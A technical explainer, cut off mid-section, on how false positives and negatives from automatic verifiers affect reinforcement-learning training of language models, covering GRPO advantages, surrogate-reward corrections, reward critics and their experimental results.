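# Correcting Noisy Verifier Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

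## How verifier mistakes enter the training reward

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on the verdicts of an automatic checker, called a verifier. The model answers a mathematics problem or programming task, the verifier accepts or rejects the answer, and the training algorithm makes accepted answers more likely. The verifier can be a suite of unit tests that runs the model's code, a program that compares the final answer with a stored one, or a second language model acting as judge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two published recipes that use RLVR. The research institute Ai2 applied it to roughly 10,000 prompts as the last stage of training its Tülu 3 models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it at large scale to produce its reasoning model R1.

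Verifiers make mistakes. A small set of unit tests misses some bugs, an answer matcher can reject a correct answer written in unusual notation, and a judging model sometimes passes a fluent wrong answer. The effect of these mistakes on the trained model depends on how the algorithm uses verdicts to update the model's parameters.

### From a verdict to an update

A language model in training is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output y a probability π(y | x) for a prompt x. These probabilities depend on the parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Sampling draws one output at random according to these probabilities, so repeated samples for the same prompt can differ. The verifier assigns each finished output a reward R(x, y), here 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it.

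Training aims to raise the average reward. A verdict on a finished text has no derivative with respect to θ, so policy-gradient methods differentiate the probabilities instead. For one prompt, the average reward is the sum of π(y | x) R(x, y) over all outputs. Only π depends on θ, and ∇π = π ∇ log π, which gives

gradient of the average reward = average of [ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

with the average taken over outputs sampled from the policy. The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the score function, the direction in parameter space that makes output y more likely. To estimate the gradient, a training program samples some outputs, multiplies the score function of each by its reward, and averages the products.

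These estimates vary widely from batch to batch. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x) from the reward, where b(x) is the same for every output to the prompt. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the score function averages to zero. The sum of π ∇ log π over all outputs is the sum of ∇π, which is the gradient of the total probability, and the total probability is always 1. For example, suppose there are two possible outputs, and the right answer has probability p, controlled by a single adjustable number (its logit). The score function is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one, so its average is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0.

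Without a baseline, a correct output that the verifier wrongly rejects has reward 0 and contributes nothing to the update. With a positive baseline, the same output has a negative advantage (its reward minus the baseline), so the update makes a correct answer less likely.

Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty, a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from that of a frozen reference model. The penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities, so verifier mistakes do not enter it, but it limits how far a misleading reward can move the policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty has become less common in verifier-based training, and many implementations switch it off. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, for example, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models without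 it.

### One GRPO step

Most of the experiments on noisy verifiers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needs a second large model to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction as the baseline. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and takes their mean reward as the baseline. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out one step in four stages:

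1. The policy generates a group of G independent outputs for one prompt.
2. The verifier gives each output i a reward rᵢ.
3. The program standardizes the rewards within the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε), where m is the group's mean reward, s its standard deviation and ε a very small constant.
4. The program multiplies the score function of each output by its advantage Aᵢ, averages over the group, and moves the parameters a small distance in the resulting direction.

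Every token of an output receives the same advantage. The full algorithm also clips the update, so that it stops pushing an output whose probability has already moved by a set proportion in the intended direction. It adds the KL penalty to the loss rather than the reward, which keeps the penalty out of the advantage. Group sizes vary a lot. DeepSeek sampled 64 outputs per question for its mathematics model, and Zhang sampled 8.

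Subtracting the group mean is nearly harmless, even though the mean includes the reward of the output being evaluated and a baseline strictly should not depend on that output. The resulting advantage equals the advantage against the mean of the other outputs multiplied by (G − 1)/G, a constant that adjusting the learning rate can offset.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the verifier accepts k outputs out of G, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Ignoring ε, each accepted output then has advantage √((G − k)/k) and each rejected one −√(k/(G − k)). A single accepted output in a group of 64 has an advantage of √63, about 7.9, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. The larger advantage helps when that output is a rare correct solution to a hard problem, but an output accepted by mistake gets the same weight. Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO,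 omit the division.

### The two error rates

The clean reward R* is what a perfect verifier would give, and the observed reward R̃ is what the actual verifier gives. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts (R* = 0, R̃ = 1), and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects (R* = 1, R̃ = 0). Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe the verifier by its false positive rate ρ0, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false negative rate ρ1, the share of correct outputs that it rejects. These rates determine a two-by-two confusion matrix whose rows each sum to 1.

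| | Verifier rejects (R̃ = 0) | Verifier accepts (R̃ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong (R* = 0) | 1 − ρ0 | ρ0 |
| Output is correct (R* = 1) | ρ1 | 1 − ρ1 |

The determinant of this matrix is (1 − ρ0)(1 − ρ1) − ρ0ρ1, which simplifies to 1 − ρ0 − ρ1. This is Youden's index, J, which equals the verifier's acceptance rate on correct outputs minus its acceptance rate on wrong ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts everything or decides by coin toss has J = 0, because it doesn't separate right from wrong. When J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

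Both rates are conditional on whether an output is correct, so they do not determine what share of accepted outputs are correct. That share also depends on how often the model is correct. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are correct, and the verifier has ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2. It accepts 80 of the correct outputs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewards go to wrong answers, although the verifier is mistaken on only 11% of the outputs and has a respectable J of 0.7. On hard prompts, where few outputs are correct, even a low false positive rate can cause most of the reward to go to wrong answers.

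### Random and systematic errors

Two verifiers with the same ρ0 and ρ1 can still err in different ways. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, given whether the output is correct, it does not depend on the prompt or on anything else in the output. If errors are random, ρ0 and ρ1 stay constant as the model changes. A systematic error is a function of the prompt and the output. The model can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers it, so ρ0 and ρ1 can change during training.

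When a model judging mathematics marks the same solution correct on one reading and incorrect on the next, its error is close to random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured this kind of instability over repeated trials. At temperature 1, the ordinary setting for random sampling, the flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, the rates were still 2.8% and 7.9%. The flips were not spread evenly across questions. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, and on one of them the flip rate reached 50%. Because the error rate differs so much between questions, these errors do not quite meet the strict definition of random error.

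An answer matcher that accepts only the reduced form of a fraction makes a systematic error. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the reference answer is 1/3 and the model writes 12/36. The matcher rejects that answer every time, and the model can avoid the penalty by learning to reduce its fractions. Cai and colleagues also cite the opposite systematic error, in which judging models accept wrong solutions that begin with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

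For code, the standard source of random error is the flaky test, which *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) describes as a test that can pass or fail unpredictably without any change to the test or the code it checks. If a correct program fails a flaky test, the verifier records a false negative that a second run might not repeat. These failures can also be correlated: 75% of the flaky tests in the same study failed in clusters with a shared cause, and the mean cluster held 13.5 tests. A single cause could therefore make the verdicts on several outputs in a group wrong at once, even if it is unrelated to their content.

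A test suite with too few tests produces systematic errors. Zhang compared MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises with an average of 3.1 tests per task, with MBPP+, which adds a far larger, automatically generated set of 105.4 tests per task. Suppose a sorting function silently drops repeated values, and none of its three original tests contains a repeated value. The suite accepts the function every time the model writes it, so training consistently rewards the bug. If the verifier's errors were random, it would reward the function on only some attempts, and the errors would even out over many attempts.

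Cai and colleagues assume that the verifier's error rates are constant and that its mistakes are independent of the randomness in the policy's sampling. They acknowledge that real verifiers can break both assumptions, and in those cases they treat ρ0 and ρ1 as effective averages.

### Four outputs, one of them correct

In a GRPO group of four outputs where only the first is correct, the clean rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. The correct output therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The table lists the advantages that result from different verifier mistakes.

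| What the verifier does | Clean rewards | Observed rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Accepts one wrong output | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Rejects the correct output | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Makes both mistakes | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Accepts one output when all are wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |

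One false positive gives a wrong answer the same upward push as the right one, and lowers the push on the right one from 1.73 to 1. One false negative on the only correct output makes all four rewards equal. The deviations from the mean and the standard deviation are then all zero, and the constant ε prevents a division by zero. The verifier's reward therefore contributes no update for this prompt, even though the model found a correct solution. The last two rows are the worst, because a wrong answer receives the full 1.73 that belongs to a lone correct one.

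These figures use the standard deviation that divides by G. Some programs divide by G − 1, which would change 1.73 and −0.58 to 1.5 and −0.5 but leave the pattern in the table the same. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect how informative the advantages are.

If the verifier's errors are random and independent, with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2 (the values Cai and colleagues used for simulated noise), it makes no mistake in 58% of groups with one correct output in four. In 22% it accepts the correct output and at least one wrong one, in 15% it rejects all four, and in 5% it rejects the correct output and accepts at least one wrong one. Averaged over all these cases, the correct output has an advantage of about 1.18 and each wrong output about −0.39. Both are smaller in magnitude than their clean values but have the right sign. So at least when errors are random, the average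 update still favours the correct answer, even though the rewards in some groups favour a wrong one.

Someone who trains on an imperfect verifier and has estimates of ρ0 and ρ1 first replaces the observed reward with a surrogate whose average equals the clean reward. They next check that this correction survives the training algorithm, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation can cancel it. Finally, they look for errors that two constant rates cannot describe and choose a remedy, which may be a better verifier.

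## Computing an unbiased surrogate reward

Given estimates of ρ0 and ρ1, a little algebra gives a new reward for each of the verifier's two verdicts, so that a correct output earns 1 on average and a wrong output earns 0. Wang, Liu and Li (2020) brought this method into reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* and called the new values surrogate rewards. They adapted it from classification with unreliable labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) had shown how to compute a loss from unreliable labels that on average equals the loss on the true labels. On one synthetic data set, its methods still classified over 88% of examples correctly after 40% of the training labels had been flipped.

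### The two equations

Write s₁ for the surrogate reward after an acceptance and s₀ for the surrogate reward after a rejection. The verifier accepts a correct output with probability 1 − ρ1 and a wrong output with probability ρ0. Each kind of output gives one equation:

(1 − ρ1) s₁ + ρ1 s₀ = 1 for correct outputs

ρ0 s₁ + (1 − ρ0) s₀ = 0 for wrong outputs

The equation for wrong outputs gives s₀ = −ρ0 s₁ / (1 − ρ0). Putting this into the equation for correct outputs and multiplying by 1 − ρ0 gives s₁ [(1 − ρ0)(1 − ρ1) − ρ0ρ1] = 1 − ρ0. The bracket is the determinant of the confusion matrix, Youden's index J, so

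s₁ = (1 − ρ0) / J and s₀ = −ρ0 / J

With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, J is 0.7, and the surrogate reward is 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.286 for an acceptance and −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.143 for a rejection. A correct output receives 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1.029 − 0.029 = 1 on average. For a wrong output, the penalties for rejections exactly offset the rewards for false acceptances, so the average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.129 − 0.129 = 0.

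Wang and colleagues state the result for any two reward values, r₊ and r₋. An observed r₊ becomes [(1 − ρ0) r₊ − ρ1 r₋] / J, and an observed r₋ becomes [(1 − ρ1) r₋ − ρ0 r₊] / J. Natarajan and colleagues' formula has the same form, with the losses on the observed and opposite labels in place of the two rewards.

For rewards of 0 and 1, both surrogate values equal the observed reward minus ρ0, divided by J. The observed reward averages ρ0 for wrong outputs and 1 − ρ1 = ρ0 + J for correct ones, so the surrogate averages 0 and 1, as the true reward does. If the verifier gives one verdict per output and J is positive, the correction is a constant shift and a positive rescaling. A baseline absorbs the shift, and the learning rate can absorb the rescaling, so the average update keeps the same direction.

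When J is negative, the correction reverses the direction of training. With ρ0 = 0.6 and ρ1 = 0.7, J is −0.3, and the surrogate reward is −1.33 for an acceptance and 2 for a rejection. Training then pushes the model towards outputs that the verifier rejects, as it should when the verifier is misleading. When J = 0, the two equations have no solution.

### Several reward levels

Some verifiers give partial credit, with M possible reward levels, R₀ to R_{M−1}. Let entry c_{jk} of the confusion matrix C be the probability of observing level k when the clean reward is level j. For each clean level, the expected surrogate reward must again equal the clean reward, which gives M equations in M unknowns. In matrix form, these are R = C R̂, where the vector R contains the clean levels and R̂ contains the surrogate value for each observed level. If C is invertible, the solution is R̂ = C⁻¹R.

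For a continuous reward, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. Narrower intervals reduce the rounding error but leave a larger matrix to estimate.

With three or more levels, random errors at constant rates can reverse a ranking even when every output gets only one verdict. Suppose a judging model grades solutions 0, 0.5 or 1, with these probabilities:

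| Clean reward | Observes 0 | Observes 0.5 | Observes 1 | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

This judge grades half-right solutions too high and fully right ones a little too low. A model trained on its grades will learn to prefer the half-right solutions, since 0.85 is more than 0.80, and no shift or positive rescaling of the grades can fix that.

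Let a, b and c be the surrogate rewards for observed grades of 0, 0.5 and 1. Subtracting the second row's equation from the third row's gives 0.1b − 0.1c = 0.5, so b is larger than c by 5. The other equations then give a ≈ −0.28, b ≈ 5.03 and c ≈ 0.03. A grade of 0.5 now earns about 5 and a perfect grade earns almost nothing, which looks wrong for any single solution but gives the required averages. A fully right solution earns 0.1 × (−0.28) + 0.2 × 5.03 + 0.7 × 0.03 ≈ 1 on average, a half-right one earns 0.5, and a wrong one earns 0. Fully right solutions receive a grade of 0.5 twice as often as half-right ones, and it is the only grade they receive more often, so nearly all the reward has to go to that grade.

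Such values make the reward very noisy. For a fully correct solution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.11 for the observed grade and 4.07 for the surrogate, about 37 times as much. The average rewards of fully correct and half-correct solutions differ by only 0.5. A trainer would need roughly 100 solutions of each kind for that difference to reach two standard errors, compared with one of each if the rewards were clean.

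The surrogate rewards are also sensitive to errors in the matrix. Suppose the trainer estimates the last row as 0.1, 0.15, 0.75, with two entries off by 0.05. The surrogates become −0.5, 9.5 and −0.5, and a fully correct solution earns 1.5 on average instead of 1.

### What the correction costs

Wang and colleagues prove that the surrogate's variance is at least that of the clean reward and at most M² R²_max / det(C)², where R_max is the largest clean reward. For two levels and a largest reward of 1, the upper limit is 4/J². This limit is loose. With ρ0 = 0.1, ρ1 = 0.2 and half of the outputs correct, the surrogate's variance is about 0.51, compared with 0.25 for the clean reward and a limit of 8.2. The variance does increase as J approaches zero, though, because the surrogate values grow without bound. Cai and colleagues identify a small J in the denominator as a source of unstable updates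 in language-model training.

For a binary reward, much of this noise comes from the verifier rather than the correction. Dividing by J = 0.7 raises the variance of a correct output's reward from 0.16 to 0.33, but it also widens the gap between the average rewards of correct and wrong outputs from 0.7 to 1. Because the standard deviation and the gap grow by the same factor, telling a correct output from a wrong one takes just as many verdicts with the raw reward as with the corrected one.

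The paper's guarantees concern Q-learning, an older algorithm than the policy-gradient methods that train language models. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the total future reward after taking each action in each state. After every step, it moves the relevant estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wang and colleagues prove that the table converges with probability 1 to the optimal values when surrogate rewards replace clean ones. The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, a known and invertible confusion matrix, and step sizes whose sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.

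In the proof, the expected error in the table shrinks by the discount factor, as it does with clean rewards, because the surrogate's average equals the clean reward. The randomness in each update stays finite because the surrogate's values are bounded. A standard lemma on random processes of this kind then gives convergence. The theorem does not cover a matrix that the agent estimates as it learns.

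A second theorem bounds the number of samples needed by a version of Q-learning that works in phases and draws a fixed number of samples for every state and action in each phase. The surrogate can be as large as M R_max / |det(C)|, and the number of samples needed to estimate an average grows with the square of the range of the values, so the bound grows with 1/det(C)². Compared with clean rewards, the bound is about 2 times as large at a determinant of 0.7 and 25 times as large at 0.2. For the three-level judge, whose matrix has a determinant of −0.08, it is 156 times as large. These are upper bounds, so a particular problem may need fewer samples. *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the surrogate to several agents learning together and also gets unbiased value estimates with higher variance.

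As a compromise, Wang and colleagues suggest training the agent on a blend of the two rewards, (1 − η) times the observed reward plus η times the surrogate, where η = 1 is the full correction. The paper's main text attaches η to the observed reward instead, but its pseudocode and experiments use the convention here, so anyone who reimplements the method should check which one applies. For the verifier with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, η = 0.5 gives average rewards of 0.9 for correct outputs and 0.05 for wrong ones, halfway between the observed and clean averages.

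In the three-level example, η = 0.5 cuts the variance for a fully right solution from 4.07 to 0.91 and ranks the solutions correctly, with averages of 0.90 for fully right and 0.675 for half-right ones. But the gap between these averages shrinks from 0.5 to 0.225. Telling the two kinds apart would take about 113 solutions of each, slightly more than with the full surrogate, so here the blend makes the updates less variable but not more informative.

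*Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) warns that in classification, a flexible model can drive an unbiased training loss of this kind below zero by fitting the errors, while its predictions on new data get worse. This danger is probably smaller when the verifier grades fresh outputs at every training step, because the model isn't trained repeatedly on the same mistaken verdict.

### Experiments on CartPole, Pendulum and Atari

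Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks and video games, where they knew the clean reward and could corrupt it deliberately. Unless they state otherwise, they trained three policies in each setting, from different random starting points. They expressed the noise level as a weight ω between 0 and 1 and built the matrix C = (1 − ω)I + ωN, where I is the identity matrix, representing a reward without errors, and N is a matrix of pure noise. With two reward levels and symmetric noise, N swaps the levels and ω is the probability of a flip. Other choices of N turn each level into one randomly chosen level or spread it randomly over all levels.

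In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns +1 for every step, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far or after 200 steps. The corruption turned +1 into −1 with probability ω. Every clean reward is +1, so there are no errors in the other direction. The table gives average scores for five learning algorithms. CEM, the cross-entropy method, searches over policies directly, and the two DQN variants estimate action values with a neural network.

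| ω | Reward in training | Q-learning | CEM | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Observed | 134.9 | 28.8 | 144.4 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| 0.3 | Surrogate, true matrix | 149.3 | 85.9 | 152.4 | 175.3 | 198.7 |
| 0.3 | Surrogate, estimated matrix | 161.1 | 82.2 | 159.6 | 186.7 | 200.0 |
| 0.7 | Observed | 56.6 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | Surrogate, true matrix | 177.6 | 87.1 | 151.4 | 185.8 | 195.2 |
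| 0.7 | Surrogate, estimated matrix | 172.1 | 83.0 | 174.4 | 189.3 | 191.3 |

The collapse at ω = 0.7 happens because the observed reward averages 1 − 2ω per step. At ω = 0.3 the average is 0.4, so longer episodes still earn more. At ω = 0.7 it is −0.4, so keeping the pole up for 200 steps loses 80 points on average, while dropping it after 10 steps loses only 4. An agent that learns well from this reward therefore learns to end the episode early, which is consistent with the scores of 12 to 17 steps. The surrogate changes an observed +1 to 5.67 and leaves an observed −1 unchanged, which restores the average to +1 per step, so longer episodes earn more again.

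This failure can occur only when rewards add up over an episode whose length the agent controls. It could happen when a judge grades every action of a software agent, but not when a verifier gives one verdict on a finished answer.

*Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes replacing noisy rewards with predictions of their average. Wang and colleagues tried a simple form of this on CartPole, using sample means as the predictions. Averaging reduces the variance of the rewards but leaves their bias, so at ω = 0.7 this method scored only between 13.2 and 16.1 with four of the algorithms and 71.1 with Q-learning. Averaging the surrogate rewards did slightly better than using them without averaging for four of the five algorithms.

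The rows with an estimated matrix need some caution. The agent estimates C by taking a majority vote over repeated observations of the same state and action. As described, the vote should return −1 as the clean reward whenever more than half of the observations are flipped. Yet the paper's curves show the estimates approaching the true rates at noise levels up to 0.9, and the paper does not explain how.

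Wang and colleagues tested the version with many levels on Pendulum, where the agent swings a pendulum upright and earns a continuous reward between about −16 and 0. They divided this range into 17 intervals. Scores closer to zero are better. With noise spread over all levels, the algorithm NAF scored −4.48 with the observed reward and −0.89 with the surrogate at ω = 0.1, and −7.35 and −2.26 at ω = 0.7. Both surrogate scores used the true matrix. With DDPG, which faced milder noise, the surrogate improved the score at ω = 0.1 only from −1.03 to −0.87.

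Wang and colleagues trained Atari agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO) for 50 million steps on each of the five games in their summary. The clean reward on a step is 1 if the agent scores and 0 otherwise. The table gives average game scores for agents trained with the observed reward and with a surrogate reward computed from an estimated matrix.

| Game | Observed, ω = 0.1 | Surrogate, ω = 0.1 | Observed, ω = 0.3 | Surrogate, ω = 0.3 |
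|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835 | 2,844 | 538 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 1,239 | 5,515 | 920 | 4,094 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 | 5,669 | 2,600 | 2,589 |
| MsPacman | 1,709 | 2,295 | 1,110 | 1,591 |
| Seaquest | 849 | 2,334 | 409 | 262 |

The paper reports average improvements of 84.6% at ω = 0.1 and 80.8% at ω = 0.3. These percentages compare the scores summed over the five games, so games with large scores dominate them. Summing the printed scores at ω = 0.1 gives 82% rather than 84.6%. Carnival alone accounts for about half of the total gain at ω = 0.1 and 70% at ω = 0.3. At ω = 0.3 the correction did not help on Phoenix and made Seaquest worse. With the true matrix, the improvements were 70.4% at ω = 0.1 and 119.8% at ω = 0.3.

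The CartPole effect can also occur in Atari, in a milder form. With symmetric noise at 0.1, the average observed reward is 0.9 for a step on which the agent scores and 0.1 for an idle step. Surviving eight extra idle steps then earns as much as scoring once more, which may explain part of the drop in performance without correction. At ω = 0.7, idle steps earn more than scoring ones. PPO on the observed reward got 0 points in Seaquest and 127 in Phoenix, compared with 493 and 4,970 when the reward was corrected with the true matrix.

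In some settings, agents trained with surrogate rewards even beat agents trained with clean rewards. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this happens because the added noise increases exploration. With three runs per setting, the smaller gaps could also be due to chance.

### The distributional reward critic

The surrogate depends only on the observed reward. If an agent earns a reward in a situation where it has earned a different one many times before, the method uses that history only to estimate C. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (first circulated in 2024), Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) train a neural network to use this history.

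The error model divides the reward range into equal intervals and uses a generalized confusion matrix. Each row of the matrix gives the probabilities that a reward from one interval is observed in each of the intervals. A reward that moves to another interval keeps its position inside the interval. With a range of 0 to 10 and five intervals, for example, an error that moves a reward of 3.1 up two intervals gives an observed reward of 7.1. The observed rewards stay continuous, and with enough intervals the model can approximate any random distortion within the range. The approximation error is at most the width of one interval.

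The network, called the reward critic, takes the current state, the action and the next state, and predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall in each interval. The method then moves the observed reward into the most likely interval. In the example above, if the critic predicts the second interval, the method moves 7.1 down by two intervals and recovers 3.1 exactly.

The critic learns by classification with an ordinal loss, which penalizes a prediction more the farther it is from the labeled interval. Averaged over noise settings, the simulated robot HalfCheetah scored 2,127 with this loss and 852 with a standard classification loss. Chen and colleagues think the standard loss fits the common low rewards and misses the rare high ones that guide the agent.

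The basic version, DRC, must be given the reward range and the number of intervals. A general version, GDRC, trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and picks the number at which the loss stops rising. It sets the range from the rewards of the last 20 rounds of training. Using all past rewards instead reduced the score on HalfCheetah without noise from 2,698 to 1,668, because the many low rewards from early training lowered the estimated maximum.

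Neither version needs the confusion matrix, but both depend on an assumption that Wang and colleagues don't need. Choosing the most likely interval recovers the clean reward only if the clean interval is the one the agent observes most often. A verifier with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.6 breaks this condition because it rejects most correct outputs, so a well-trained critic would label them wrong. The surrogate still works for this verifier, with J = 0.3 and values of 3 and −0.33. In the three-level example, the most common grade is 1 for both half-right and fully right solutions, so a critic would treat them as equal.

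Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated robots, with three numbers of intervals and four noise levels, for a total of 48 settings with 50 random seeds each. All methods ran on top of PPO. DRC had the best score, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of the 48 settings, while the best competing method did so in 11. GDRC, which needs no prior information, also reached 44 when compared with only the two other methods that need none. The table shows one noise setting, with ten intervals and half of the rewards moved to a wrong interval. Higher scores are better, which for Reacher means closer to zero.

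| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on observed reward | 2,188 | 948 | 1,464 | −42.4 |
| Averaging by reward estimation | 2,104 | 1,166 | 1,727 | −77.8 |
| Surrogate with true matrix | 2,632 | 763 | 884 | −19.0 |
| DRC | 2,687 | 2,279 | 2,238 | −5.4 |
| GDRC | 2,664 | 2,259 | 2,170 | −20.5 |

Even with the true matrix, the surrogate did worse than no correction on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the surrogate ignores the state and action, and because they left its scaling constant at 1, since tuning it requires clean rewards. The critic also did poorly on HalfCheetah with six intervals and 70% of the rewards moved, where DRC scored −3 and GDRC 540, far below the 2,698 that GDRC reached without noise. GDRC adds modest computation, taking 34 minutes per run compared with 26 for plain PPO.

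The same paper repeats the two control tasks of Wang and colleagues, and the surrogate's advantage mostly disappears. On a version of CartPole that lasts up to 500 steps, DQN with the observed reward averaged 394, 313, 278 and 252 steps at noise levels of 0.1 to 0.4. The surrogate with the true matrix averaged 264, 382, 352 and 228, and DRC averaged 455, 455, 435 and 332. On Pendulum at ω = 0.5, the uncorrected agent scored −166, the surrogate with the true matrix −188, and the surrogate with an estimated matrix −168. At ω = 0.7, the scores were −323, −291 and −348 in the same order, with standard errors above 30.

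The two sets of CartPole results conflict less than they first appear to, because they come from different noise levels. Chen and colleagues stopped at 0.4, where each step still has a positive average reward and the uncorrected agent already aims at the right behaviour. The large gains in the earlier paper came at 0.7, where the average reward is negative and the uncorrected agent aims at the wrong behaviour. Below 0.5 the noise doesn't reverse the sign of the average reward, so the surrogate adds variance without much benefit.

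### Error rates that differ between outputs

Everything so far assumes a single confusion matrix for all states. Some restriction on the errors is necessary, because Everitt and colleagues proved that without one, every agent can be misled. Wang and colleagues show that a separate matrix for each state also works. The surrogate is then unbiased in each state, and the state whose matrix has the smallest determinant sets the variance and sample bounds. However, each state needs enough observations of its own.

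*CleanRM* (2026) extends this to reward models, the networks that learn to score outputs from human feedback. It estimates two error rates for each training example and solves the same two equations for its loss. The corrected loss is unbiased if the estimated rates are right, and the two rates must sum to less than 1 for every example. In principle, such a method could handle an answer matcher that fails only on unusual notation, but the trainer would first have to know on which outputs it fails.

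Other papers keep the constant rates and apply the formula to new kinds of verifier. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer and uses a vision model to judge whether they completed their tasks. It treats that judge as a noisy binary verifier and modifies PPO with a correction derived from the work of Wang and colleagues. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adds a noise correction to GRPO.

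## Applying the correction in language-model training

With a binary reward and constant error rates, the surrogate reward of Wang and colleagues only shifts and rescales the observed reward, which already gives the correct update direction on average. Standard GRPO removes that shift and rescaling before it computes an update. Two research teams have still reported better models after correcting the reward, so their gains must come from something other than a corrected update direction.

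### The average uncorrected gradient

At constant error rates, the observed reward of an output averages ρ0 + J·R*. If the errors depend on nothing else about the output, the average uncorrected gradient for one prompt is

average of [ R̃ · ∇ log π ] = ρ0 · average of [ ∇ log π ] + J · average of [ R* · ∇ log π ]

The score function ∇ log π averages to zero, so the first term on the right vanishes. The second term is J times the clean gradient. This gives

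average uncorrected gradient = J × clean gradient

This holds in the earlier example with two possible outputs, where the right answer has probability p and the clean gradient is p(1 − p). With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, J is 0.7, and the uncorrected gradient is 0.8p(1 − p) − 0.1(1 − p)p = 0.7p(1 − p), which is J times the clean gradient.

Every component of the gradient shrinks by the same factor, so its direction stays the same as long as J is positive. If all prompts share the same rates, this also holds for the average gradient over the training set. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change this, because it scales the noisy and clean gradients equally. Individual updates are still noisier than clean ones, because the identity holds only on average.

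Cai and colleagues motivate their corrections by saying that training on the noisy reward biases the gradient. Under their assumptions, the bias affects only the gradient's length.

### Group standardization cancels the surrogate

Suppose a trainer replaces each reward r in a GRPO group with a·r + b, where a is positive. The group mean m becomes a·m + b, and the standard deviation s becomes a·s. The advantage of output i is then

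(a·rᵢ + b − a·m − b) / (a·s) = (rᵢ − m) / s

This is the advantage it had before, apart from the negligible effect of ε.

In the group with observed rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the surrogate rewards at ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2 are 1.286, −0.143, −0.143 and −0.143. Their mean is 0.214 and their standard deviation is 0.619. The accepted output has an advantage of (1.286 − 0.214)/0.619 = 1.73, and each rejected output has an advantage of −0.58, the same as without the correction. Standardization preserves only the sign of a, so the surrogate still reverses every advantage when J is negative.

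In Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the shift cancels and the rescaling remains, so the surrogate multiplies every advantage by 1/J.

### The backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues point out this cancellation themselves and change GRPO to avoid it. Their backward correction computes the surrogate r̂ = (r̃ − ρ0)/J for each output, subtracts the mean surrogate of the other outputs in the group (a leave-one-out baseline), and divides by a scale s. The scale is a fixed number or a slowly moving average, never the current group's standard deviation. Substituting the formula for r̂ shows what this amounts to:

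advantage of output i = (r̃ᵢ − mean of the other outputs' r̃) / (J·s)

The shift by ρ0 cancels, so both error rates appear only through J, in one positive factor that multiplies every advantage in the training run.

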